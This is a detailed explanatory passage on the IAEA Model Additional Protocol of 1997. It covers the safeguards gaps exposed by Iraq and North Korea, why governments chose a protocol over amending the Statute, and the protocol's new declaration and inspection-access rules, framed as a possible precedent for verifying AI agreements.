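# The IAEA Model Additional Protocol: wider inspection powers without amending the treaty, and whether AI verification could follow the same route

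## What could the IAEA inspect before 1997, and what did Iraq reveal?

The Model Additional Protocol is a standard text that states can use to give international inspectors wider rights to look for secret nuclear work. The Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (the IAEA, or the Agency) approved it on 15 May 1997, six years after inspectors in Iraq uncovered a nuclear weapons programme that the Agency's routine visits had missed. Each state that accepts it signs its own protocol with the Agency, and the Agency's founding treaty does not change. This arrangement interests people who want AI verification, meaning checks on whether states or companies keep agreed rules about building or using AI. Before the protocol, inspectors had fairly broad formal powers but could do rather little in practice.

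### The Agency, the treaty and the agreements

Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear energy and to check that nobody diverts it to weapons. The agency is based in Vienna, and its founding treaty, the Statute, sets out its purposes and structure. All member states meet once a year in the General Conference. The 35-member Board meets about five times a year and approves every inspection agreement. The staff, including the inspectors, form the Secretariat under a Director General. Hans Blix, a Swedish lawyer and former foreign minister, held that post from 1981 to 1997.

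The Agency's checks are called safeguards. States declare their nuclear material, keep accounts of it, and let inspectors compare the accounts with what is actually there. At first safeguards mainly reassured exporters, who wanted to know that the reactor or fuel they had sold was being used for peaceful purposes. The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) made the task much larger. Under the treaty, the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 promise to negotiate towards disarmament, every other party must give up nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, and all may share in peaceful nuclear technology. According to an IAEA brochure, negotiations on a safeguards agreement must start no later than the day a state deposits its ratification and finish within 18 months. Many states ignored this timetable, and in September 2002, 49 of the 182 states required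 to have an agreement still had none in force.

The kind of agreement determines how much inspectors may see. A non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT concludes a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its nuclear material. The template is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153.

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT. They have item-specific agreements, which cover only particular facilities and materials. According to the IAEA, these states agree to let it verify that those items do not further any military purpose. India's agreement (IAEA, 2008) lets inspectors look at "any items subject to this Agreement" but does not cover anything India keeps off the list.

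The five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) have no duty under the NPT to accept inspection. Each has made a voluntary offer that opens some civilian facilities to the Agency. The American offer goes back to 1967, when Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected to a treaty that would impose inspection only on non-nuclear-weapon states, according to *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, from the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation. The United States signed its agreement with the Agency in 1977, and it entered into force in 1980.

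Only a comprehensive agreement obliges a state to declare all its nuclear material. Blix told the Board in March 1995 that undeclared material matters far more in a state with such an agreement than in a nuclear-weapon state or one outside the NPT (the minutes are in the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System*, 1995). India can run a reactor that inspectors never see without breaking any commitment to the Agency, but Iraq could not, because it had a comprehensive agreement.

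### Counting declared material

A comprehensive agreement covers a wide range of material but gives inspectors limited methods. It applies to all "source or special fissionable material" (in practice uranium, thorium and plutonium) in all of a state's peaceful nuclear activities, and the Agency has both the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to all of it. The Agency aims to detect in good time any diversion of "significant quantities" to weapons. It sets that quantity at eight kilograms for plutonium.

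The main tool is material accountancy, which is bookkeeping with measurements. Within weeks of the agreement's entry into force, the state sends in an initial report of all its nuclear material. It divides its plants into "material balance areas", where staff can measure whatever enters or leaves, and it reports each change. From time to time the operator measures the stock physically. For each area the Agency then states one figure:

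material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − measured closing stock

Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 100 kilograms, receives 50 and ships 40. It should hold 110. If the measured stock comes to 109.5, half a kilogram is unaccounted for, and the inspectors have to judge whether measurement error could explain it.

IAEA inspectors compare reports with plant records, take their own measurements, and use seals and surveillance devices to monitor plants between visits. On a routine inspection they may go only to "strategic points" that the Agency and the state agree in advance for each plant. They normally give between a day's and a week's notice, although they may make some visits unannounced. The 1972 text also caps inspections at 50 inspector-days a year for each reactor.

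The sum above can only reveal a loss of material that was once recorded. Uranium that a state never reported is not counted in the opening stock, the additions or the closing stock, so the account still balances.

### What inspectors found in Iraq

Iraq's comprehensive agreement dates from 29 February 1972, according to the IAEA's register. Under it, inspectors went twice a year to the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre, where they saw two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. Leslie Thorne, who had worked in the Agency's safeguards department and then led one of the 1991 inspections, writes in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992) that the areas open to inspectors took up not much more than a quarter of the site. Newspapers had speculated for years about the rest, but the Agency had no hard information, and national governments held what little existed.

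That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when United Nations Security Council Resolution 687 of 3 April required Iraq to declare all its weapons-usable nuclear material and related facilities, and asked the Agency to inspect them. Iraq replied on 18 April that it had nothing to declare, but after a query from the Agency it admitted on 27 April to having some material and facilities. In May, the first inspection team found Tuwaitha in ruins from precise bombing, with signs that someone had later wrecked some buildings further and spread debris to hide evidence. At Tarmiya, supposedly a transformer factory, the inspectors noticed an electricity supply far too big for one.

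Reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large discs just outside Tuwaitha as soon as the team had left. The second team went to find the discs. Guards refused to let the inspectors into a military camp, but two of them climbed a water tower at the gate and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two others raced round by car and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying the equipment, some of it left uncovered in the rush.

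The discs were magnets for enriching uranium by electromagnetic isotope separation. Natural uranium contains less than one per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and a bomb needs a far higher share. The magnets bend the path of charged uranium-235 atoms slightly more than that of the heavier uranium-238, so the two land in different places. The United States used this method in the Manhattan Project and then dropped it as uneconomic. Thorne warns against calling it obsolete for that reason, since computers and modern magnets had improved it and Iraq was not concerned about the expense.

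On 7 July Iraq admitted to a large enrichment programme. The chronology in the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991) lists four methods Iraq had explored: gaseous diffusion, gas centrifuges, chemical exchange and the electromagnetic process, on which it had done most of its work. Iraq also revealed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium it had never reported, some from Brazil, Niger and Portugal and some a by-product of its own fertiliser industry. In September inspectors seized papers in central Baghdad, and Iraqi officials held the inspectors in a car park for days to stop them leaving with the papers. One progress report described work on an implosion weapon. Later assessments put Iraq on course to produce large amounts of highly enriched uranium by the mid-1990s.

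The *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (2010), a history from Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, places part of Iraq's secret work in buildings next to the ones under inspection. Iraqi officials told the IAEA that nearly all the chemical enrichment work had taken place at Tuwaitha. One secret activity took place inside the inspected plants themselves. Iraq made uranium fuel, irradiated it in the IRT-5000 reactor at Tuwaitha, which the Agency was inspecting, and separated about six grams of plutonium from it. That amount is trivial compared with eight kilograms, but the episode does not fit easily with any account in which Iraq simply hid things where inspectors could not go.

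Sources differ slightly on why twice-yearly visits missed all this. The Brookhaven history mainly blames the system, because the agreement effectively confined inspectors to points in declared facilities and gave them little information about the rest of the country. The Secretariat argued in 1995 that the weakness had been practical, not legal, because the agreements had always covered material a state ought to declare as well as material it did declare. Both can be right, since the Agency's legal duty covered all nuclear material in Iraq but its inspectors had routine access only to the strategic points.

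The inspectors who uncovered the programme used powers from the Security Council rather than the safeguards agreement. The Council had acted under Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter, which allows it to bind states without their consent. Resolution 687 let a special UN commission designate extra sites for the Agency to inspect, whether or not Iraq had declared them. Resolution 707, in August, demanded unrestricted access and inspection flights across the country, and ordered a halt to nearly all nuclear activity. These powers were imposed on Iraq after it lost a war, and the Agency could not use them in any other state.

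### Special inspections and North Korea

The Agency had one way of going further under its ordinary agreements, the special inspection. INFCIRC/153 allows one if the Agency considers a state's information inadequate for its task, and it can reach places beyond those open to routine visits. But the Agency needs some reason for suspicion, and in Iraq it had had only press rumours. It must also obtain the extra access "in agreement with the State". If the state refuses, the dispute can go to the Board or to arbitration. If the matter is urgent, the Board may call on the state to act without delay, and if the Agency still cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted, the Board may report the state to the Security Council.

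North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but brought its safeguards agreement into force only in 1992. Italy complained at the 1991 IAEA General Conference that North Korea was still attaching conditions when the Board approved the draft that September. After the agreement took effect, inspectors took samples that did not match the country's account of how much plutonium it had separated. In February 1993 Blix asked for a special inspection of two sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that appeared to hold waste from that work. North Korea refused, calling them military sites, but the Board backed the request. In March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, and in April the Board found it in breach of its agreement and reported it to the Security Council. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect, and left the IAEA itself in 1994. The Acronym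 Institute, a British disarmament group, reported from a later General Conference that members were still calling on North Korea to comply and to preserve the evidence needed to check its initial report.

The Agency did much better in this case than in Iraq, detecting a false declaration from its own samples within about a year. But it could not gain the access it sought. A special inspection is effectively an accusation, and a government with something to hide has every reason to treat it as one.

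### Correct and complete

By then Agency officials distinguished between correct and complete declarations. A declaration is correct if what the state reported is true, and complete if the state reported everything. Accountancy tests correctness well. Blix compared traditional safeguards to a man who looks for his lost key under a street lamp because the light is better there. He added that the comparison was slightly unfair, since there were many keys under the lamp and somebody had to count them. But the Agency also had to look for undeclared material, which it had not tried to do before Iraq.

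South Africa had dismantled its own nuclear weapons before it joined the NPT in July 1991 and signed a safeguards agreement that September. The General Conference asked the Agency to check whether South Africa's declaration was complete, and inspectors did so with a great deal of help from the government. The Agency had now tested completeness twice, in Iraq with the Security Council's backing and in South Africa with the government's cooperation, but it had no routine method for states where it had neither.

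The Board said in February 1992 that the Agency must provide assurance on both counts. In December 1993 the Secretariat launched Programme 93+2, a two-year review of how to do so, and its first full proposals reached the Board in March 1995. Blix described the existing confidence that states had no undeclared material or plants as "virtually non-existent".

In summing up that debate, the Chairman said that safeguards should provide for "verification by the Agency of the correctness and completeness of States' declarations", so as to give credible assurance that a state had no undeclared nuclear activities. Cuba wanted that sentence removed. Brazil supported stronger safeguards but insisted that any new obligation come from voluntary negotiation, not from the Agency's reading of old agreements. The Philippines complained that states with comprehensive agreements already carried an unfair share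 of the burden, and asked for a study of how the measures might apply to other states. India resisted any mention of that idea in the text. After talk of a vote and a forty-minute break, the Chairman took his text as accepted, and the minutes record it as decided.

In the text, the Board expressly took no decision on any particular measure or its legal basis, and Blix had already told members that some measures would need a further legal instrument with each state. Governments also disagreed about what the Board had done. The United Nations (1995) record of the NPT review conference shows Australia arguing that the Board had taken a decision, while other delegations wanted to refer only to the Chairman's conclusions.

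## Why did governments write a new protocol instead of amending the Statute?

By March 1995 the Board wanted inspectors to check whether a state had declared everything, but it had not settled where they would get the legal right to do so. Governments had six options, which differed in how many states had to agree and which states the result would bind.

| Route | What it needed | Whom it would bind |
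|---|---|---|
| Amend the Statute | Two-thirds of the votes cast at the General Conference, then acceptance by two-thirds of all members | Every IAEA member, including those that voted against |
| Amend the NPT | A majority of all parties, including the five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the Board, then ratification by a majority that again includes them all | Parties that ratified |
| Read existing agreements more broadly | A statement by the Board or the General Conference | In theory, every state with a comprehensive agreement, though any of them could dispute the reading |
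| Ask for voluntary cooperation | Each state's permission | Nobody |
| Exchange letters, or extend the subsidiary arrangements | Agreement between the Agency and each state | States that agreed |
| Write a protocol | A model text from the Board, then agreement between the Agency and each state | States that agreed |

(Subsidiary arrangements are the technical papers that set out how a safeguards agreement works in practice.)

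### The two amendments

Article XVIII of the Statute, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), sets out how to amend it. Any member may propose an amendment, and the Director General sends the text to all members at least 90 days before the General Conference considers it. If the Conference approves the amendment, each government then decides whether to accept it under its own constitution. Once two-thirds of members have accepted, the amendment binds all of them, though a member unwilling to accept it may leave the Agency.

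An amendment might have forced the United States to leave the Agency. Under a 1957 act, which appears in Justia's *2019 US Code* (2019), the authority for American participation lapses if the Senate formally refuses an amendment that the other members have adopted.

An amendment on inspections would also have applied to the wrong states. A new duty in the Statute would have bound India, Israel, Pakistan and the five nuclear-weapon states, all members of the Agency, as much as Germany or Japan. But North Korea was no longer a member, so an amendment would not have applied to it.

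The NPT was no easier to change. Its amendment clause gives a veto to each nuclear-weapon state and to every party with a seat on the Board. The parties had just agreed, in May 1995, to extend the treaty indefinitely, and few probably wanted to reopen its text.

The *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, the Brookhaven history, lists neither amendment among the alternatives. So governments do not seem to have considered and rejected a Statute amendment. They argued instead about whether they needed a new text at all, because of what the Statute already allowed.

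### Why the Statute needed no change

Article III.A.5 of the Statute authorises the Agency to apply safeguards to materials and equipment that it supplies, to an arrangement between states if the parties ask, and, if a state asks, to "any of that State's activities in the field of atomic energy".

Those last words are very broad. They are not limited to nuclear material, or to plants that a state has declared. A workshop that makes parts for enrichment centrifuges may never hold a gram of uranium, but its work is plausibly an activity in the field of atomic energy, and a state could ask the Agency to check it. (Whether the words could stretch to AI is a separate matter, for a later section.)

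Where safeguards apply, Article XII of the Statute also gives inspectors "access at all times to all places and data", as far as they need it to account for nuclear material and check that the state is keeping its promises. The restriction to strategic points, which had hampered the Agency in Iraq, came from the agreements that governments had negotiated under the Statute.

Amending the Statute would not have given the Agency wider access, because inspectors would still have needed each state's consent. The Statute already authorizes inspections, but it makes the Agency's work subject to agreements with states and requires the Agency to respect their sovereign rights.

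This also made the procedure much simpler. The Statute gives the Board authority to carry out the Agency's functions, lets it set up committees, and allows it to decide most questions by a simple majority. The Board could therefore approve a model text without a vote in the General Conference, and no parliament had anything to ratify until its state chose to sign.

### Could the old agreements stretch?

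If wider inspections required states' consent, states may already have given it. In September 1991, with the Iraq case still recent, the United States told the General Conference that the standard agreement already provided for special inspections of undeclared sites and that states should let the Agency use its full powers. Nobody had yet proposed a new legal instrument.

Opinion shifted as the proposals grew more specific. In early 1992 the Secretariat suggested that states report their exports, imports and production of nuclear material and sensitive equipment. It asked them to do so voluntarily because parts of the scheme clearly went beyond the agreements. In 1993 the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, an expert panel that advises the Director General, recommended much wider access to information and places. Germany replied that most of this would probably fall outside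 the existing agreements. The United States now wanted the Secretariat to draft new protocols.

In February 1995 the Secretariat described two possible views of the Agency's legal powers. It started from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires states to interpret a treaty in good faith, by the ordinary meaning of its words, in context and in the light of its object and purpose. On the broad view, the Agency has a duty to verify both that nobody has diverted declared material and that no undeclared material exists, so the agreements must give it whatever powers that duty requires. On the restrictive view, the Agency may have such duties, but it can use a particular measure only if the agreement expressly allows it.

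Under the broad view, the Agency may ask for a list of a country's uranium mines, or for access to a workshop that holds no nuclear material, because it cannot do its job otherwise. Under the restrictive view, it needs a clause that authorizes each request, and INFCIRC/153 has none for the workshop.

Governments took positions on this at the Board in March 1995. Egypt preferred the restrictive reading. Sudan, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries, said that several of the measures went beyond existing arrangements and needed new authority. France, speaking for the European Union, thought such measures would require an additional, explicit and voluntary commitment from each state.

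Spain's delegate disagreed and warned against being too formalistic. He argued that the agreements were meant to stop the diversion of nuclear material and that nothing the Director General proposed openly contradicted them. The Board or the General Conference could therefore, he said, adopt an interpretative declaration, a formal statement of what the existing texts mean, instead of amending anything.

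A declaration would have been the fastest route, because it would have covered every state with a comprehensive agreement at once, without requiring their signatures. The Secretariat advised against it, although it stood to gain the most. It said that the Board was free to interpret the Statute and INFCIRC/153 liberally because those were the Agency's own texts, but that each safeguards agreement was a contract between the Agency and a state, and one side could not decide alone what a contract meant.

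North Korea's refusal of a special inspection supports this caution. If a government could defy an express clause, it could have refused inspectors even more easily when they had only an implied right.

The Secretariat also told the Board that states could allow extra measures voluntarily but could later withdraw permission, and that the Agency needed something more stable. Blix therefore warned that some measures would need a new legal instrument with each state.

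### One form for everyone

The Secretariat first meant to let each government choose the form of that instrument. Its May 1995 paper offered longer subsidiary arrangements, an exchange of letters or a protocol to the safeguards agreement, because states differed in their legal systems and in how much power they thought the Agency already had. A government that thought the Agency already had broad powers might regard a letter as enough, while one that thought its powers were limited would want a treaty text.

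At the June Board the United States supported this flexibility, provided that every version was binding and had the same content. It saw another advantage in not having to debate the exact limits of the Agency's existing powers. France, again speaking for the European Union, wanted the terms to be identical for all states and to have the same legal force as the comprehensive agreements.

The European view largely prevailed. By the end of 1995 the Secretariat had drafted a protocol, which in May 1996 it called a "uniform and transparent mechanism" for all states with comprehensive agreements. According to the Brookhaven history, the reasons were uniformity and the wish to avoid rival interpretations, and the Board debated the underlying legal question very little given how much depended on it. Most governments either wanted explicit new authority or were prepared to assume that the Agency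 needed it, which avoided a legal argument that might never have been settled.

### What the Agency could do at once

Programme 93+2, the Secretariat's review of safeguards, sorted its proposals by legal basis. Part 1 contained measures that the Secretariat believed the existing agreements already allowed, and Part 2 contained those that needed new authority.

Sometimes a single technique fell under both Part 1 and Part 2, depending on where inspectors used it. In environmental sampling, inspectors wipe surfaces and a laboratory checks the wipes for minute traces of uranium and plutonium, which can show what a plant has really been doing. Sampling in places that inspectors could already enter belonged to Part 1, and sampling anywhere else belonged to Part 2.

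In June 1995 the Board took note of the plan to start on Part 1, on the understanding that the Secretariat would settle the details and any concerns with the states involved. The IAEA reported that by the end of June 1997 inspectors had taken initial samples at eight enrichment plants in five states and at 39 hot cells in 26 states. Hot cells are shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material, including the separation of plutonium. The Agency also tested unannounced inspections and cameras that sent images by satellite from a Swiss storage site to Vienna.

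But states could be slow to cooperate even when the Secretariat believed it was fully entitled to ask for information. In December 1995 it sent a questionnaire about national accounting systems to 59 states and two regional bodies, and asked for replies by the end of February. It had 17 by the end of March and 25 by the end of July, according to the IAEA's report to the 1996 General Conference.

Part 2 contained the more ambitious measures, mainly a much fuller declaration from each state and access to many more places. The Secretariat expected the whole programme to cost about 5.3 million dollars in 1997 and 6.5 million in 1998, and hoped that savings on routine inspections would offset the extra time. It also asked states to apply the Part 2 measures voluntarily, as far as they could, until their own protocols took effect.

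### Committee 24

On 14 June 1996 the Board set up the Committee on Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System, known as Committee 24, to turn the Secretariat's draft into a model text. Any member of the Agency could take part, as could non-members that had a comprehensive safeguards agreement or were required to conclude one, but no non-members came to the first two sessions. Sixty-one states attended, along with the European Commission and the joint inspection agency of Argentina and Brazil.

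Blix had suggested that a committee meeting for perhaps two weeks in July would move the programme towards a conclusion, but the committee took four sessions over nine months. The January 1997 session alone had 19 daytime and seven evening meetings.

The protocol went through six complete drafts. The Secretariat wrote the first three, dated November 1995, February 1996 and May 1996. The committee went through the third draft article by article in July and again in October. Its chairman then produced a "rolling text", which put disputed wording in square brackets and set the alternatives side by side. Two further drafts followed in January and February 1997, and on 3 April the committee agreed on the final version.

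Some small changes in wording bear on the question of consent. The chairman's first draft described the protocol as meant for states "willing to strengthen" safeguards. Algeria proposed replacing "willing to" with "in order to", and the committee accepted this without discussion. Another change made the model the "standard", rather than the "basis", for protocols with states that have comprehensive agreements. The Brookhaven history observes that such wording implies that these states ought to accept a protocol. But nobody proposed or debated an actual obligation, and the text leaves the decision to each government.

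The committee also decided that a protocol would supplement a safeguards agreement, which would stay in force, and that the protocol would prevail if the two conflicted. States could therefore leave INFCIRC/153 as it was, including the cap on inspector-days and the other protections they had won in the early 1970s.

The talks ended quickly partly because the committee began with a nearly complete draft. *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* (2010), a Brookhaven paper, points this out. The draft was the product of five years of study, field trials and consultation. The states that most wanted stronger inspections also made concessions to those worried about cost and the burden on industry. For instance, the Secretariat had once hoped to verify both imports and exports of nuclear equipment, but under the final text states report only exports, with no systematic checking. The paper adds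 several political causes, including strong American leadership, Blix's steady involvement, and Iraq's inability to influence the discussion after losing a war. The nuclear-weapon states' promise to accept some of the measures themselves was indispensable.

The Board met in special session on 15 May 1997 and approved the model without changing it. It asked the Director General to use the model as the standard for states with comprehensive agreements, and he wrote to every state with a safeguards agreement, inviting it to conclude a protocol. The Board must still approve each protocol. Approving the model did not by itself change the Agency's powers in any country.

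### What became of a real amendment

Two years later the members did try to amend the Statute. On 1 October 1999 the General Conference approved a change to Article VI that would enlarge the Board from 35 members to 43. The change then needed acceptance by two-thirds of all members.

The amendment to Article VI of the Statute still lacks the acceptances it needs to enter into force. The IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025) lists 68 acceptances as of 12 June 2025, out of the 120 needed. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute* records two more, from Niger in December 2025 and Senegal in April 2026, which brings the total to 70. The number needed also rises with membership. The Agency had 180 members in September 2025 and was about to gain another, as the IAEA (2025) noted during that year's General Conference, and with 181 members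 the threshold becomes 121.

Acceptances have also slowed. Forty-one members accepted the amendment in roughly the first five years, to the end of 2004, and only 29 have done so in the more than 21 years since. At the later rate, the amendment would come into force in the early 2060s. The Dutch Treaty Database's list of acceptances includes Britain, France, Germany and Japan, but not the United States, Russia, China or India.

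Governments seem to leave amendments to the Statute pending mainly because nothing forces them to act. Enlarging the Board would dilute the influence of its existing members, but a second amendment, to Article XIV, would merely let the Agency budget for two years at a time instead of one. It too was still on the IAEA's General Conference papers in 2025, more than 25 years after the Conference approved it.

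The comparison is limited because neither of these amendments responded to a crisis. A proposal on inspections, made while Iraq was still in the news, might have moved faster. Amendment was also possible in principle, since members had already changed the Statute three times, with effect in 1963, 1973 and 1989. But the membership was smaller then, and all three changes concerned the make-up of the Board.

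More importantly, a protocol takes effect in each state that concludes it, while an amendment has no effect until enough members accept it. By March 2009, 90 parties to the NPT had concluded additional protocols, and inspectors could use the new powers in all of them. The Article VI amendment had been accepted by 49 members by then and still had no effect.

Being voluntary also makes the protocol weaker than an amendment. Once an amendment passes, members that oppose it must accept it or leave the Agency. A state that dislikes the protocol can decline to sign it and keep its membership, its vote and its existing safeguards agreement.

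### The dispute over what the Agency could already do

Governments had avoided deciding whether the old agreements let the Agency look for nuclear material a state might be hiding, or only check what the state had declared. Lawyers later took the question up again. It matters for any state that has a comprehensive agreement but no protocol.

Laura Rockwood, for many years the Agency's leading safeguards lawyer and one of the protocol's negotiators, argues that the safeguards agreement itself requires the Agency to ensure that safeguards apply to all of a state's nuclear material, and that a state cannot reduce that duty by leaving material off its list. She bases this partly on the negotiating record of INFCIRC/153.

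A good deal of the history supports her, including the Board's 1992 statement on completeness and the Chairman's summing-up of 1995. Special inspections would also make little sense if the Agency had no right to look beyond a state's declaration. Germany made a similar point in December 1995, when it told the Board that existing rights, above all special inspections, gave the Agency an effective tool for serious cases. It thought those cases called for a new "safeguards culture" rather than new legal powers.

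Dan Joyner, an American law professor, takes the opposite view. In Arms Control Law's *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014), he complains that the source Rockwood uses has very little on what any state except the United States thought when governments negotiated INFCIRC/153. He prefers the Brookhaven volumes because they report many delegations' views on what he considers essentially the same question, and he thinks they clearly support him. He quotes their conclusion that the protocol's existence suggests, "politically, if not also legally", that the Agency lacked the authority without it.

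His argument has some force. Egypt, the Group of 77 and the European Union all told the Board that measures going beyond the agreements needed new consent, and the Secretariat accepted this. It is hard to see why the Agency spent four years obtaining the protocol if it could already do everything in it.

But the passage he quotes concerns "protocol measures", that is, the new declarations and the new rights of entry. The delegates of 1995 were mostly arguing about whether the Agency may use these without a protocol, which is a separate question from whether it may ask if undeclared material exists. Even under the restrictive reading that the Secretariat offered them, the Agency might have a duty to look for undeclared material, and only the means of doing so had to be explicit. The records are also summaries that leave out the private talks where delegates often dealt with the hardest points,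 so the absence of the second question from them proves little.

Rockwood seems to have the better case on the Agency's duty, but Joyner is right that the Agency needs a protocol to use the protocol's tools. In a state that has not signed one, the Agency can ask about a suspicious building, compare the answer with satellite pictures and press reports, and ultimately demand a special inspection, but it has no routine way to get inside.

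## What new powers does an additional protocol give inspectors?

A state with an additional protocol must give the IAEA much more information and let inspectors into places that hold no declared nuclear material. The model text, INFCIRC/540, has 18 articles and two annexes. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) contains the full text of the articles. According to the IAEA's *Additional Protocol*, a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement that adopts a protocol must accept every provision, while states with other kinds of agreement may choose which measures to accept.

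### The link to the safeguards agreement

Under Article 1, a state's existing safeguards agreement (the base agreement) also applies to its protocol wherever the two are compatible. If they conflict, the protocol prevails.

Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in the Brookhaven history *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional*, show that Committee 24 argued for most of its existence about how to link the protocol to the safeguards agreement. An early draft by the chairman would have sorted the provisions of INFCIRC/153 into four lists, according to whether the protocol left them unchanged, supplemented them, replaced them or was unrelated to them. The United States objected, which spared the committee a review of 116 paragraphs. Germany and Belgium then wanted the text to call the protocol "an integral part" of the safeguards agreement, while France, Argentina, Japan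 and Iran wanted that phrase removed. The American delegation thought the underlying concern was Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which is itself a party to its members' safeguards agreement and would have to share the new duties with them. The Secretariat confirmed that the legal effect would be the same with or without the phrase, and it was dropped.

A state without a safeguards agreement cannot have a protocol. The protocol relies on that agreement for its clauses on duration and dispute settlement. Routine inspections continue under the old rules, and special inspections remain available. The new visits are called "complementary access".

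### What a state must declare

A comprehensive safeguards agreement mainly covers nuclear material. Article 2 of the protocol also requires a state to declare much of what it would need to produce and use that material, including work that involves no nuclear material.

The state must describe any research on the nuclear fuel cycle (the steps from uranium mine to waste store) that its government funds, authorises or controls, and say where that research takes place. This covers work to develop particular processes, such as enrichment, fuel fabrication or reprocessing (the chemical separation of plutonium from used fuel). It excludes basic scientific, medical and agricultural research.

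For each nuclear site, the state must supply a map and describe every building, including its use and, if not obvious from that, its contents. At Tuwaitha, this would have covered the buildings that routine inspectors could not enter. The state marks out the site's boundary, but it must include buildings there that provide essential services, such as waste stores and certain hot cells. Because a government could still draw the boundary tightly, the Agency may also ask about activities at places outside it that the Agency thinks may be connected with the site.

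The state must list its uranium mines and the plants that concentrate the ore, and give their capacity. It must also declare stocks of more than ten tonnes of uranium or twenty of thorium at one location, even if the material is not yet pure enough for fuel or enrichment. A state would now have to declare uranium like that produced as a by-product of Iraq's fertiliser industry.

Two annexes extend the declaration to industry. Annex I lists manufacturing and construction activities, such as making centrifuge rotor tubes or building hot cells, and the state must report the location and scale of each. Annex II lists equipment and non-nuclear material, and the state must report every export of these items with its quantity and destination. If the Agency asks, the importing state must confirm what the exporter reported. (The Board can amend both lists, as the next section explains.)

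The state must also give its general plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years, once the relevant authorities have approved them. The Secretariat included private companies' plans in its early drafts but dropped them before Committee 24 met.

Most of this is due within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force. The state sends an update by 15 May each year, even if nothing has changed, and reports exports every quarter. Much of the expanded declaration is descriptive, and the model does not require detailed accounts of ore and raw uranium. The Agency uses the declaration to judge whether the parts of a country's nuclear programme are consistent with one another.

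A signed protocol can divide these duties between several parties. Thirteen European Union states and Euratom signed the Centre for International Law's *1998 Protocol Additional to the Agreement Between the Republic of Austria* (1998) with the Agency. It follows the model closely but splits the declarations. The states declare their research, manufacturing, exports and plans, Euratom declares mines and raw uranium, and both declare the buildings on nuclear sites. Only goods that leave the Community count as exports, so the quarterly report includes centrifuge parts that a German firm sends to Brazil but not those it sends to the Netherlands.

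### Where inspectors may go, and for what reason

Under Articles 4 and 5, the grounds for access depend on the type of place. The Agency needs no suspicion to visit places on a nuclear site, or a declared mine or store of nuclear material. It may choose among them "on a selective basis" to assure itself that they hold no undeclared material or activity. It may visit other places only to resolve a question about whether the state's declaration is correct and complete, or an inconsistency in that declaration. A narrower rule covers decommissioned plants.

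| Place | Reason required | Minimum notice | What inspectors may do | If the state cannot give access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any place on a nuclear site | None beyond assuring that nothing is undeclared | 24 hours, or 2 hours during another visit to the site | Look, take environmental samples, measure radiation, apply seals | No substitute |
| Declared mines, and declared stores of raw uranium, exempted material or certain waste | None beyond assuring that nothing is undeclared | 24 hours | Look, count items, measure and sample material, read records of its quantity and origin | No substitute |
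| Decommissioned plants | Confirming that the plant is out of use | 24 hours, or 2 hours during another visit to the site | Same as on a nuclear site | No substitute |
| Declared research and manufacturing off site, and confirmed import addresses | A question or inconsistency | 24 hours | Look, take environmental samples, measure radiation, read production and shipping records | Every reasonable effort by other means |
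| Anywhere else the Agency specifies | A question or inconsistency | 24 hours | Take environmental samples first; look and measure radiation if the samples settle nothing | Every reasonable effort at adjacent places or by other means |

An inspector at a reactor who notices a new shed behind the cooling plant can ask to see inside it on two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances, without implying that anything is wrong. If the shed were on an industrial estate across town, the Agency would need a reason connected with the state's declaration, would have to give a day's notice, and might have to start by taking samples.

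The notice must be in writing and give the reasons for the visit and the planned activities. Access takes place during working hours unless the state agrees otherwise. State officials may accompany the inspectors but may not delay them. If there is a question or inconsistency, the Agency must let the state explain before requesting access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. In either case, it must hear the state before drawing a conclusion.

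Comprehensive safeguards agreements and additional protocols both allow the Agency into military facilities for safeguards purposes, as Kerr and Nikitin (2017) point out in *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, a memorandum for the United States Congress. North Korea had refused a special inspection on the grounds of military status.

Inspectors can arrive at a day's notice only if they already have visas. Under INFCIRC/153, a state has 30 days to say whether it accepts each inspector whom the Director General proposes. Under the protocol, the state has three months to object, and the inspector is accepted if it does not. It must then issue a visa within a month of a request, valid for at least a year and for multiple entries. Inspectors may also use satellite links to send data to Vienna.

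### "Mechanistically or systematically"

The two tests were a compromise over the main purpose of the protocol. The Secretariat's drafts named the places inspectors could enter and, for most of them, did not limit the purpose of access. Japan, Egypt and Brazil wanted access only where there was a question or inconsistency to resolve, and Brazil wanted the inconsistency to be "significant". Australia, with support from Greece, Sweden, New Zealand and Denmark, replied that inspectors also had to check that a state's declared programme matched its holdings and its capacity to produce nuclear material. The United States wanted largely unrestricted access on nuclear sites. It also wanted inspectors to be able to pursue hidden plants in other places, and warned that without this the Agency would be "fighting the last war".

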